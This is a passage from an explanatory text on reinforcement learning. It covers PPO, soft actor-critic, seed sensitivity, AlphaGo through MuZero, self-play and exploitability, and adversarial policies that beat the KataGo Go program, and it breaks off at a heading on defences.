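If the ratio is 1.5, the action has become 50% more likely since the agent collected the data. Multiplying the ratio by the advantage gives an objective that rewards making good actions more likely. PPO also computes a second version in which the ratio can't leave the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and takes the smaller of the two:

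L = E[min(ratio × Â, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â)]

With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2:

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +2 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| 1.5 | −2 | −3 | −2.4 | −3 | Makes the action less likely |
| 0.5 | +2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | Makes the action more likely |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |

A good action that is already 50% more likely contributes 2.4 whether its ratio is 1.5 or 1.6, so raising its probability further gains nothing. Taking the minimum ensures that a bad action that has become 50% more likely still has a gradient, which pushes its probability back down. A bad action can become more likely because an update for one junction also changes the policy at others.

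In each round of training, the current policy acts in many copies of the environment for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each step. It then goes through this batch of steps several times in small portions, adjusting the actor with the clipped objective and the critic with its prediction error. It often adds a small bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. It then discards the batch, and the updated policy collects the next one.

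Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with clipping averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. Versions that penalized the KL divergence instead averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest in 30, but ACER, an older method that reuses past data, had the better final score in 28.

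The clip removes the incentive for a large change but doesn't prevent one. All ratios are 1 at the start of each round, so the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping, and a large step can push ratios past the limit. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues measured this on a simulated humanoid in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). The largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit, although the average KL divergence stayed small when the settings were well tuned.

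### Soft actor-critic

PPO discards its data after a few passes. *Soft actor-critic*, or SAC, stores its data in a replay memory as DQN does, but can also handle continuous actions. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents the method as a way to reduce the amount of data needed by methods such as PPO, which require new samples for almost every update.

SAC maximizes the reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are. A *temperature* T sets the size of the bonus. For fixed action values, the best policy under this objective chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's value. If two actions have values 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and over 99.99% of the time at 0.1. The agent therefore explores most where its value estimates for the actions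 are close.

A typical version repeats these steps:

1. Act, and store the state, action, reward and next state in the replay memory.
2. Draw a random batch of old transitions.
3. For each one, let the current policy choose an action a′ in the next state s′, and form the target r + γ[min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − T log π(a′ | s′)], where Q₁ and Q₂ are slowly updated copies of two critics.
4. Move both critics towards the target.
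5. Adjust the actor so that its actions score higher on the critics' estimates plus the entropy bonus.

SAC can reuse old data because an action value describes what follows a given action in a given state, whichever policy chose that action. Unlike PPO's actor, SAC's actor learns from the critic's gradient. Its action is a mean plus scaled random noise, so a small change in its weights shifts the action slightly, and the gradient gives the direction that raises the estimated value. This requires no model of the environment, but any error in the critic directly distorts the actor's updates. SAC also combines all three elements of the deadly triad. Taking the lower of two value estimates counteracts overestimation but does not guarantee stable learning.

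The original soft actor-critic algorithm was sensitive to the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by ten. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), Haarnoja and colleagues made the algorithm adjust the temperature automatically to keep the entropy near a target, which largely removed the need to tune the temperature by hand for each task.

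### Fresh data or old data?

The choice between PPO and SAC depends mostly on how long it takes to collect new experience compared with computing updates. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) calls PPO the de facto standard for training legged robots. Its experiments ran 8,192 simulated robots at once, for 24 steps of 0.02 seconds each per round. Each robot moved for only about half a second, but together they produced over an hour of experience. PPO suits fast simulators because a simulator running on a graphics processor can replace that hour quickly, so discarding it wastes little time. A single physical robot would need more than an hour to collect the same batch. Such large batches also average out much of the noise in the policy gradient. The driving simulator Gigaflow also trains its policies with PPO.

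Sabatini and colleagues traced SAC's earlier poor performance in such simulators to three causes. The simulators allowed joint commands far outside the useful range, so SAC's early exploration was erratic. One-step targets passed rewards back too slowly on rough ground, and switching to five-step returns helped. SAC also treated the simulator's time limit as a fall. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.97, a robot that could walk forever has a value of about 33, but treating the time limit as the end makes the target for the last step 1. A rough correction can be enough for PPO because it uses each batch only once, while SAC may reuse the same faulty target many times.

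With these changes, SAC matched PPO's reward on five four-legged robots and exceeded it on two humanoids, using reward functions that other engineers had designed for PPO. SAC still took longer to train, with 200 gradient steps per round to PPO's 20, larger networks and a lower learning rate. Sabatini and colleagues think this gap will be hard to close.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about speed in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. Their tuned version of SAC trained humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics processor, much faster than PPO. The advantage was clearest when the simulator pushed the robot hard every one to three seconds. They found that simulation was often the bottleneck on uneven ground, which makes reusing data more attractive even in a simulator.

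The two groups used different rewards, network designs and hardware, and each put most of its effort into tuning SAC. Seo and colleagues kept their reward functions to fewer than ten terms, which Sabatini and colleagues criticise as engineering for a particular task. Seo and colleagues got better results from averaging the two critics' estimates than from taking the lower one. Only their networks used layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, and this may explain the difference. So off-policy learning can compete with PPO in simulation, but which one finishes first depends on the set-up.

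### Random seeds and details in the code

A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It determines the network's initial weights and the random actions during exploration, so two runs that differ only in their seeds gather different data and may learn different policies.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed that results from a few training runs can be misleading. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with identical settings but different random seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to make this split, so at least one was bound to show a large difference. But a researcher who has only five runs can't tell whether they are a lucky group.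 According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Network size and the choice of implementation mattered just as much. PPO averaged 2,201 points on HalfCheetah with a small policy network and −1,180 with a larger one. Three published implementations of TRPO, with the same network size, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205. Henderson and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so the larger network might have done better with a different learning rate. This makes it hard to judge an algorithm from its score.

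Engstrom and colleagues looked for the source of such differences in PPO's standard code. They found nine details that the original paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and observations, gradually lowering the learning rate, and limiting changes in the critic's predictions. They then trained PPO and TRPO with and without these details, using at least 80 agents for each average:

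| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On all three tasks, adding the details could change the score more than switching between PPO and TRPO. Much of PPO's reported advantage over TRPO therefore came from these details. The evidence against clipping itself is weaker. PPO without clipping did about as well as standard PPO on Humanoid but clearly worse on Walker2d, and Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details only for the version without clipping. In the original PPO experiments, removing the clip without such tuning had led to very poor scores. Clipping may be most useful for making PPO less dependent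 on careful tuning.

Researchers now have clearer standards for experiments, although the algorithms remain sensitive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends running several seeds, measuring the variation and saving enough information to repeat each run, and warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". Seo and colleagues published their code, as did Sabatini and colleagues, so others can check the kind of detail that Engstrom and colleagues had to uncover.

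Simulation results have also become easier to reproduce. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a simulator that returns exactly the same result for the same inputs. Five PPO runs of a hovering task with the same random seed produced identical learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied widely. Exact repetition helps engineers find bugs, but it doesn't make training with a new seed more likely to succeed.

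Neither SAC nor PPO has proved more stable in general. Haarnoja and colleagues reported in 2018 that SAC, unlike other off-policy methods, gave very similar results across seeds, but Sabatini and colleagues found in 2026 that its results varied more than PPO's on their robots. A team that needs only one working robot can train ten policies and keep the best, but it usually ranks them by their reward in the simulator. On one of the humanoids that Sabatini and colleagues trained with SAC, high rewards didn't always come with natural movement, so the policy with the highest reward may not be the one an engineer would choose.

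## How did AlphaGo combine learning with search?

A trained policy can choose a move instantly, but a Go program has time to look ahead first. Players have about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are around 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves. DeepMind's AlphaGo examined only a tiny fraction of them. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the two kinds of network that guided its search. A policy network selects moves worth examining. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop there instead of playing on to the end.

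### Imitation, self-play and a value network

The first stage of training was behaviour cloning. DeepMind trained a 13-layer network to predict the human's next move, using about 30 million positions from strong players' games on an online Go server. The best version predicted 57.0% of moves correctly on held-out test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. This version averaged its predictions over the eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The network that AlphaGo used in its matches scored 55.4% and took 5 milliseconds. When each version was used in AlphaGo's search, the more accurate one won only 5% of its games against the faster one, presumably because it had time to examine far fewer positions.

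DeepMind also trained a much simpler *rollout policy* on human games. It predicted only 24.2% of the moves, but took 2 microseconds to choose a move.

In the second stage, a new network started with the weights of the imitation policy and trained with REINFORCE, receiving a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It played each batch of games against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself, from a pool that grew by one version every 500 batches. Varying the opponent kept the network from learning to beat only its latest version. After 1.28 million games, which took one day on 50 graphics processors, the new network beat the imitation policy more than 80% of the time. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

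The third stage trained the value network to predict the result of a game from any position in it. DeepMind first trained it on all the positions from the human games. The mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and result) was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The network had memorised the results of individual games, because successive positions differ by only one stone and every position in a game has the same result. A 200-move game therefore provides 200 closely related examples with one label.

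To prevent this, DeepMind generated 30 million new games and took one position from each. The imitation policy played the opening moves, up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one completely random legal move, and the reinforcement-learning policy finished the game for both sides. DeepMind added the position just after the random move to the training set, labelled with the game's result. The random move made the positions more varied without biasing the labels, because the stronger policy played every move after the recorded position.

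The error was now 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing, so the gap between them had almost disappeared. The test error is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the new data came from self-play rather than human games. One evaluation by the finished network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the reinforcement-learning policy, and took 15,000 times less computation.

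### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search*, or MCTS, had been the standard method in strong Go programs for years before AlphaGo. It builds a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a move. For every move in the tree, the program stores a prior probability P from the policy network, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the simulations that passed through it. Each simulation has four phases:

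1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. *Expansion.* It adds a new position to the tree, and the policy network gives each legal move there a prior. (AlphaGo waited until a position had about 40 visits before adding it.)
3. *Evaluation.* AlphaGo estimated the value of the position at the edge in two ways and averaged them. One estimate came from the value network, and the other from a *rollout*, a fast game in which the rollout policy played both sides to the end.
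4. *Backup.* The program adds one visit to every move along the path and includes the new estimate in each move's average.

Values change sign between the two players, so the search also looks for the opponent's best replies. The score used in selection is

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network gives a high prior and the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and the position has had 100 visits. Move X has a prior of 0.6, an average value of 0.50 and 80 visits. Move Y has a prior of 0.4, an average value of 0.45 and 20 visits.

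X: 0.50 + 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.574

Y: 0.45 + 0.4 × 10 / 21 = 0.640

The search tries Y next, even though X looks better so far. If Y's average stays at 0.45, the program visits it 12 times before it returns to X. If one of those visits finds a strong continuation, Y's average rises and it gets more visits. AlphaGo used an exploration constant of 5, so it explored considerably more than in this example.

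When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the most visited move. It may have tried the move with the highest average value only twice and overestimated it both times. A move gets many visits only if it keeps looking good as AlphaGo examines it more closely.

### Why the weaker policy guided the search better

The reinforcement-learning policy easily beat the imitation policy, but AlphaGo played better when its search used priors from the imitation policy. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

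The selection formula shows why this could matter. With c = 1 and 100 visits, an untried move with a prior of 0.1 gets a bonus of 1.0, so the search will try it at once. If policy-gradient training has reduced its prior to 0.001, the bonus is 0.01, and it reaches 0.5 only after 250,000 visits to the position. Ignoring the second-best move does little harm when the policy plays alone, but it may keep a search from trying a move that would have turned out to be the best. This explanation is plausible, but it appears in the 2016 paper only as an untested presumption.

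The value network, by contrast, worked better when trained on games played by the stronger reinforcement-learning policy. AlphaGo therefore used that policy in its matches only through the value network, not to suggest moves.

DeepMind measured the contribution of each component by removing it and playing a tournament. Strength is on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games:

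| Version of AlphaGo, on one machine | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network (simple move patterns supplied the priors) | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

The value network and the rollouts worked best together, probably because their errors differ. The network approximates the result of a game between strong players. A rollout gives an exact final score, but for a game played with weak moves.

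### The matches

The complete single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a larger version running on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a formal match. It also won three of five informal games, which had less thinking time and which the players had agreed beforehand would not count. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap.

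Five months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul, losing the fourth game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that commentators at first took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Imitation alone would be unlikely to produce such a move, because the imitation policy gives high probabilities to moves that people play. The search can still choose a move with a low probability if the move's estimated value stays high as the search examines it further.

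### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo's search played far better than its policy network alone, but the 2016 training never used the search to improve the policy. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, used its search to do this. It started from random play and learned without human games (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). It replaced the separate policy and value networks with one network that had two outputs, and it did not use rollouts.

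In each position of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero runs a search and chooses its move according to the visit counts. It then stores three things: the position, the share of visits that each move received (π), and the eventual result of the game (z, which is +1 or −1). The network learns to predict π and z from the position, and the improved network guides the search in the next games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the loss function that training minimizes:

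loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the predicted result and p(a) is the predicted probability of move a. The last term penalizes large weights, and its constant c is unrelated to the exploration constant.

In the earlier example, X had 80 of 112 visits, or 71%, when the search returned to it, while the network had given it a prior of 60%. The second term of the loss is about 0.63 with the old priors and would fall to its minimum of 0.60 if the network predicted 71% for X and 29% for Y. If the network also predicted a value of 0.3 and the player won, the first term would be (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and training would raise the predicted value.

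Search thus acts as *policy improvement*. It starts with the network's probabilities and shifts them towards moves with higher values. The network then learns to make the same choice without searching, as in behaviour cloning, except that the expert is the program's own search, so the next search starts from a better policy. This is a large-scale version of how dynamic programming alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

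Search also gives the policy more specific feedback than REINFORCE. Without a baseline, REINFORCE raises the probability of every move the winner played, including the bad ones. AlphaGo Zero trains the policy on a separate target for each position, and the search may favour a different move from the one the program played.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) gives this improvement a mathematical basis. It proves that the visit shares approximately follow the policy that maximizes expected value minus a penalty for departing from the network's priors. The penalty weakens as visits accumulate, so with the values of X and Y fixed, X's share would rise from about 70% after 100 visits to about 93% after 10,000. DeepMind had designed the selection formula by hand, without this theory.

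With few simulations, visit counts only roughly approximate that ideal policy. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes how to compute the ideal policy directly instead, by finding the probabilities that make the selection scores of all moves equal. *MiniZero* (2023), which compares several algorithms of this family, notes that training can fail when the search is too small. A search that relies on wrong values may shift the policy towards a worse move, however many simulations it runs.

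At the start of training, all the values are wrong, so the first useful information has to come from the rules. The rules determine who won each finished game and give an exact result whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game. The network can learn to judge nearly finished positions first, and searches from earlier positions can then use those judgements.

AlphaGo Zero also had to avoid the narrow priors that had made AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning policy a poor guide for search. It added random noise to the priors at the root of each search, so that the search could still explore moves with very low priors. Its training targets kept some probability on every move that the search had explored in depth, which may explain why it didn't need human games as a source of varied moves.

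After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. After 40 days it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie. AlphaGo Zero needed only four of Google's TPU chips to play, while the version that faced Lee had used 48. Training took far more hardware. A 2018 survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimates that generating the games took around 2,000 TPUs and doubts that researchers with ordinary resources could repeat the experiment.

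Groups outside DeepMind have reproduced the method's success, though at first only with a great deal of hardware. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that ELF OpenGo, an open-source version, reached superhuman strength after two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors and beat professional players. KataGo, another open-source program, improved the training method and was ten times as efficient as the community project Leela Zero, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

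### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese game related to chess. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game but used almost the same settings. AlphaGo Zero predicted the chance of winning, but chess can end in a draw, so AlphaZero predicts the expected result, counting a draw as 0. It also stopped using rotations and reflections of the board, which worked for Go, because chess pawns only move forward and so a position can't be turned around.

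AlphaZero also simplified the training loop. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far, and a new network had to win 55% of its games against that one to replace it. AlphaZero updates one network continually and always plays with the latest version.

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in matches of 100 games, with one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
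|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs built on decades of specialised work. AlphaZero's Go result is weaker evidence of progress than it may look, because its opponent was not the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days.

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero's network directed its search to far fewer lines of play, but the way the search combined evaluations may also have helped. Traditional chess programs use *alpha-beta search*, which assumes best play by both sides and carries the evaluation of a single final position back to the start. If a neural network badly overestimates one position, alpha-beta search is likely to select that estimate,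 just as the maximum in Q-learning favours overestimated actions. MCTS averages over many positions, so some of the errors cancel out. This argument comes from the 2017 paper, which compares complete programs and doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

### MuZero

AlphaZero knew the rules of each game and used them in three places within its search: to work out the position after a move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero learns a model that takes over all three. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide it into three functions:

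- The *representation* function turns the current board or screen, together with recent history, into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*.
- The *dynamics* function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- The *prediction* function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

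To simulate a sequence of three moves, MuZero computes the hidden state of the current position once and then applies the dynamics function three times. The tree search works almost as before, but with hidden states in place of board positions.

In training, MuZero starts from a position in a stored game and runs the model through the next five actions the player took. At each step, it compares the predicted policy with the search's visit shares at that point, the predicted value with the later result, and the predicted reward with the actual one. A single gradient step then adjusts all three functions. In Atari games, where rewards arrive during play, the value target is an n-step return that bootstraps from the search's value estimate.

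The hidden state only has to contain what the model needs to predict policies, values and rewards. It doesn't have to describe the board, and no term in the loss trains it to do so. A model that predicted every pixel of an Atari screen would spend much of its capacity on details, such as the background, that don't affect the choice of action.

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go. Its learned model still worked well in searches of ten seconds per move, although searches during training had lasted about a tenth of a second. MuZero also beat R2D2, the best previous Atari program, which did not plan, in 42 of 57 games.

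Planning contributed much less in the Atari games than in Go. MuZero's scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and the policy did well even without a real search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate in Atari. Search still helped during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, they replaced MuZero's training targets with Q-learning's, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. The Q-learning version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. With only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions, MuZero still learned to play well, so the danger of small searches that *MiniZero* mentions doesn't arise in every game.

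MuZero works without the rules only while it plans. During training it played real games, in which the environment enforced the rules and provided the result. The main Atari experiments used 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play at normal speed. A second version reran the search on old games with the latest network to produce new training targets, and did well with a hundredth of that experience. The model was deterministic, predicting one outcome for each action, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left random outcomes to later work.

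### What Go makes easy

Go is easier for the network to learn because a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board, the board is symmetrical, and most moves consist of placing one stone. Chess has none of these advantages, but AlphaZero succeeded at it too, which suggests that the method depends on other features that the two games share.

The rules of Go are exact, so the program can simulate 50 moves ahead and know what the board will look like if both players make those moves. If a simulator had a 1% chance of a serious error at each step, only about 60% of its 50-step simulations would be free of serious errors. MuZero's results in Go show that a learned model can be accurate enough for long searches, but the model learned from a game whose rules never vary and in which a move has only one possible outcome.

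The rules of Go also determine a clear winner, so DeepMind did not have to decide how much a safe position is worth compared with a fast attack.

Finally, Go can be simulated quickly. AlphaZero played 21 million games in 34 hours, using 5,000 TPUs. A person playing one game an hour without a break would need about 2,400 years to play as many. AlphaZero also ran 800 simulations for each move, or roughly 2.5 trillion in total if games averaged 150 moves. The program could also return to any earlier position and try a different move.

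Formal mathematics has the same three features: a computer can check each step of a proof by exact rules, the proof is either valid or not, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search, and Hassabis describes it as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo. Together with the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Unlike theorem proving, Go has an opponent, and self-play trains a program only against opponents that play much as it does.

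## Why can superhuman Go programs lose to weak opponents?

Go is a *two-player zero-sum game* because one player's win is the other's loss. For such games, game theory defines perfect play as a *minimax* policy, which gets the best possible result against an opponent who knows the policy in full and always finds the best reply to it. That result is the *value* of the game. If both players use minimax policies, neither can gain by changing, and the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*. The *exploitability* of a policy is how far its result against the best reply falls below the value of the game.

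In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's policy has an exploitability of 0.25. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and choosing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

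Perfect play in Go needs no randomness, because both players see the whole board and take turns. But nobody can compute a perfect policy for Go, or exactly how exploitable a Go program is. Training an opponent against the program gives only a lower bound on its exploitability, since a better opponent may exist.

### Self-play can go round in circles

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by finding the best reply to its latest version. If it starts with rock, it switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Every version beats the one before it, so training seems to be going well, yet every version has an exploitability of 1.

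*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, finds the best reply to the average of all past play instead. Starting from rock, and switching whenever two options are equally good, the program plays rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, and so on. After 10 rounds it has played rock four times and the others three times each, and the exploitability of this average is 1/10. After 100 rounds it is 1/100. Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that the average converges to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. The latest choice keeps changing, so a program that kept only its latest version would still be fully exploitable.

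Training against a pool of past versions is a rough form of fictitious play. AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning policy trained this way, but only against opponents its own training had produced. DeepMind went further with AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, where many strategies beat one another in cycles. AlphaStar trained in a *league* of main agents and exploiters. The main agents learned to beat every agent in the league. Some exploiters trained only against the current main agents, and others looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Copies of the exploiters then joined the league, so the main agents had to learn to beat them.

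AlphaZero and KataGo use neither a pool nor a league, and there was a reasonable argument that Go doesn't need one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work arguing that games like Go become more *transitive* as skill increases, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C too.

The convergence proofs don't guarantee that a Go program trained by self-play has no weaknesses, because they assume exact best replies and an exact average over past play. In practice, training moves a large network towards a better reply in small gradient steps, and the program plays with the latest network rather than an average of past ones. The network also learns only from positions that its games reach. If it wrongly rates a type of position as safe, its opponent, a copy of the same network, makes the same mistake and doesn't attack,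 so the error may never lead to a loss in training.

### Game four against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol came after it had misjudged a position for several moves. It was ahead in the fourth game when Lee played move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. DeepMind later reported that AlphaGo had estimated the probability of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wrote during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply at move 79. The value network still put its chance of winning at about 70% then, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

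The low probability helps explain why the search hadn't prepared for the move. With AlphaGo's exploration constant of 5, a prior of one in 10,000 adds a bonus of only 0.05 to the move's score after 10,000 visits to the position. The low probability doesn't explain why the value network was still wrong after Lee played the move. One game also doesn't show that the weakness was repeatable, and Lee lost the fifth game.

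### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues found repeatable weaknesses in simulated humanoid robots that had learned contests, such as running past an opponent, by self-play. They trained adversaries against these robots, and some won by falling over and lying in odd positions, which made the runner stumble without any contact. The robots were far from human ability, so more capable policies might have been immune.

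Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They estimated that its network alone plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo is better than any human when its search uses more than 128 visits per move. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. While training and playing, it could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but it couldn't see the weights. This is called *gray-box* access, and anyone who can run a copy of a program has it. KataGo stayed fixed throughout.

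Training followed the AlphaZero method with four changes:

1. The adversary started as a small network with random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have required more access, and might have led to a better Go player instead of an exploit.
2. It played against KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves.
3. When its search looked ahead to KataGo's turns, it took the moves from KataGo's own policy network. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent finds good replies, whereas this one could plan around KataGo's actual mistakes.
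4. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more.

The first adversary trained for 20.4 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It claimed one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was much stronger. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed, apparently treating the scattered stones as already dead, and the adversary passed too. But under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, stones count until they are captured, so the area around them didn't count as KataGo's territory. After its last move, KataGo predicted a win by 134 points on average, but it lost by 86 once the adversary passed.

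This attack failed against KataGo with even a modest search, and it was easy to block. Wang and colleagues prohibited KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the patched program, and the second adversary found a more serious weakness. It used 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of their lower estimate for KataGo's training, and about one million games compared with KataGo's 57 million. Searching 600 visits per move, it also beat KataGo without the patch:

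| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Another group had already attacked a copy of AlphaZero with a similar method. Their attack won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. But that copy had never played against people, and estimates of its strength range from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman.

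### A ring of stones

A player captures a connected group of stones by filling its last *liberty*, an empty point next to the group. The second adversary wins by capturing a group that forms a closed ring. In a game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary played poorly from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small group that looked dead. KataGo's stones gradually surrounded that group and formed a ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. It played elsewhere, and the adversary later captured the whole ring.

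In such games KataGo usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence, often until one move before the capture. To test whether the ring itself causes the error, Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a stone or two. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but did not affect the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that Go networks struggle to judge ring-shaped groups, which are rare in normal games.

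The strategy is simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. Other players have used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The adversary itself, with no further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

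### Why ordinary players beat the adversary

One of Wang's co-authors, a Go novice, beat both adversaries. The second adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level.

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, so it never needed to learn sound Go. Its plan gives away most of the board and works only if the opponent ignores the danger to the ring. A person can escape by capturing the small group inside the ring. Against people, the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict moves, which put it at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, because the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

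KataGo beats professionals, beginners beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. The argument for transitivity implies that a rock-paper-scissors cycle like this should be uncommon at this level of skill. A rating based on ordinary opponents therefore can't reveal such a weakness. The assumption that opponents are familiar held in almost every game people played with KataGo, and its users hadn't found the ring attack in the three years after its release in 2019.

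### Three defences

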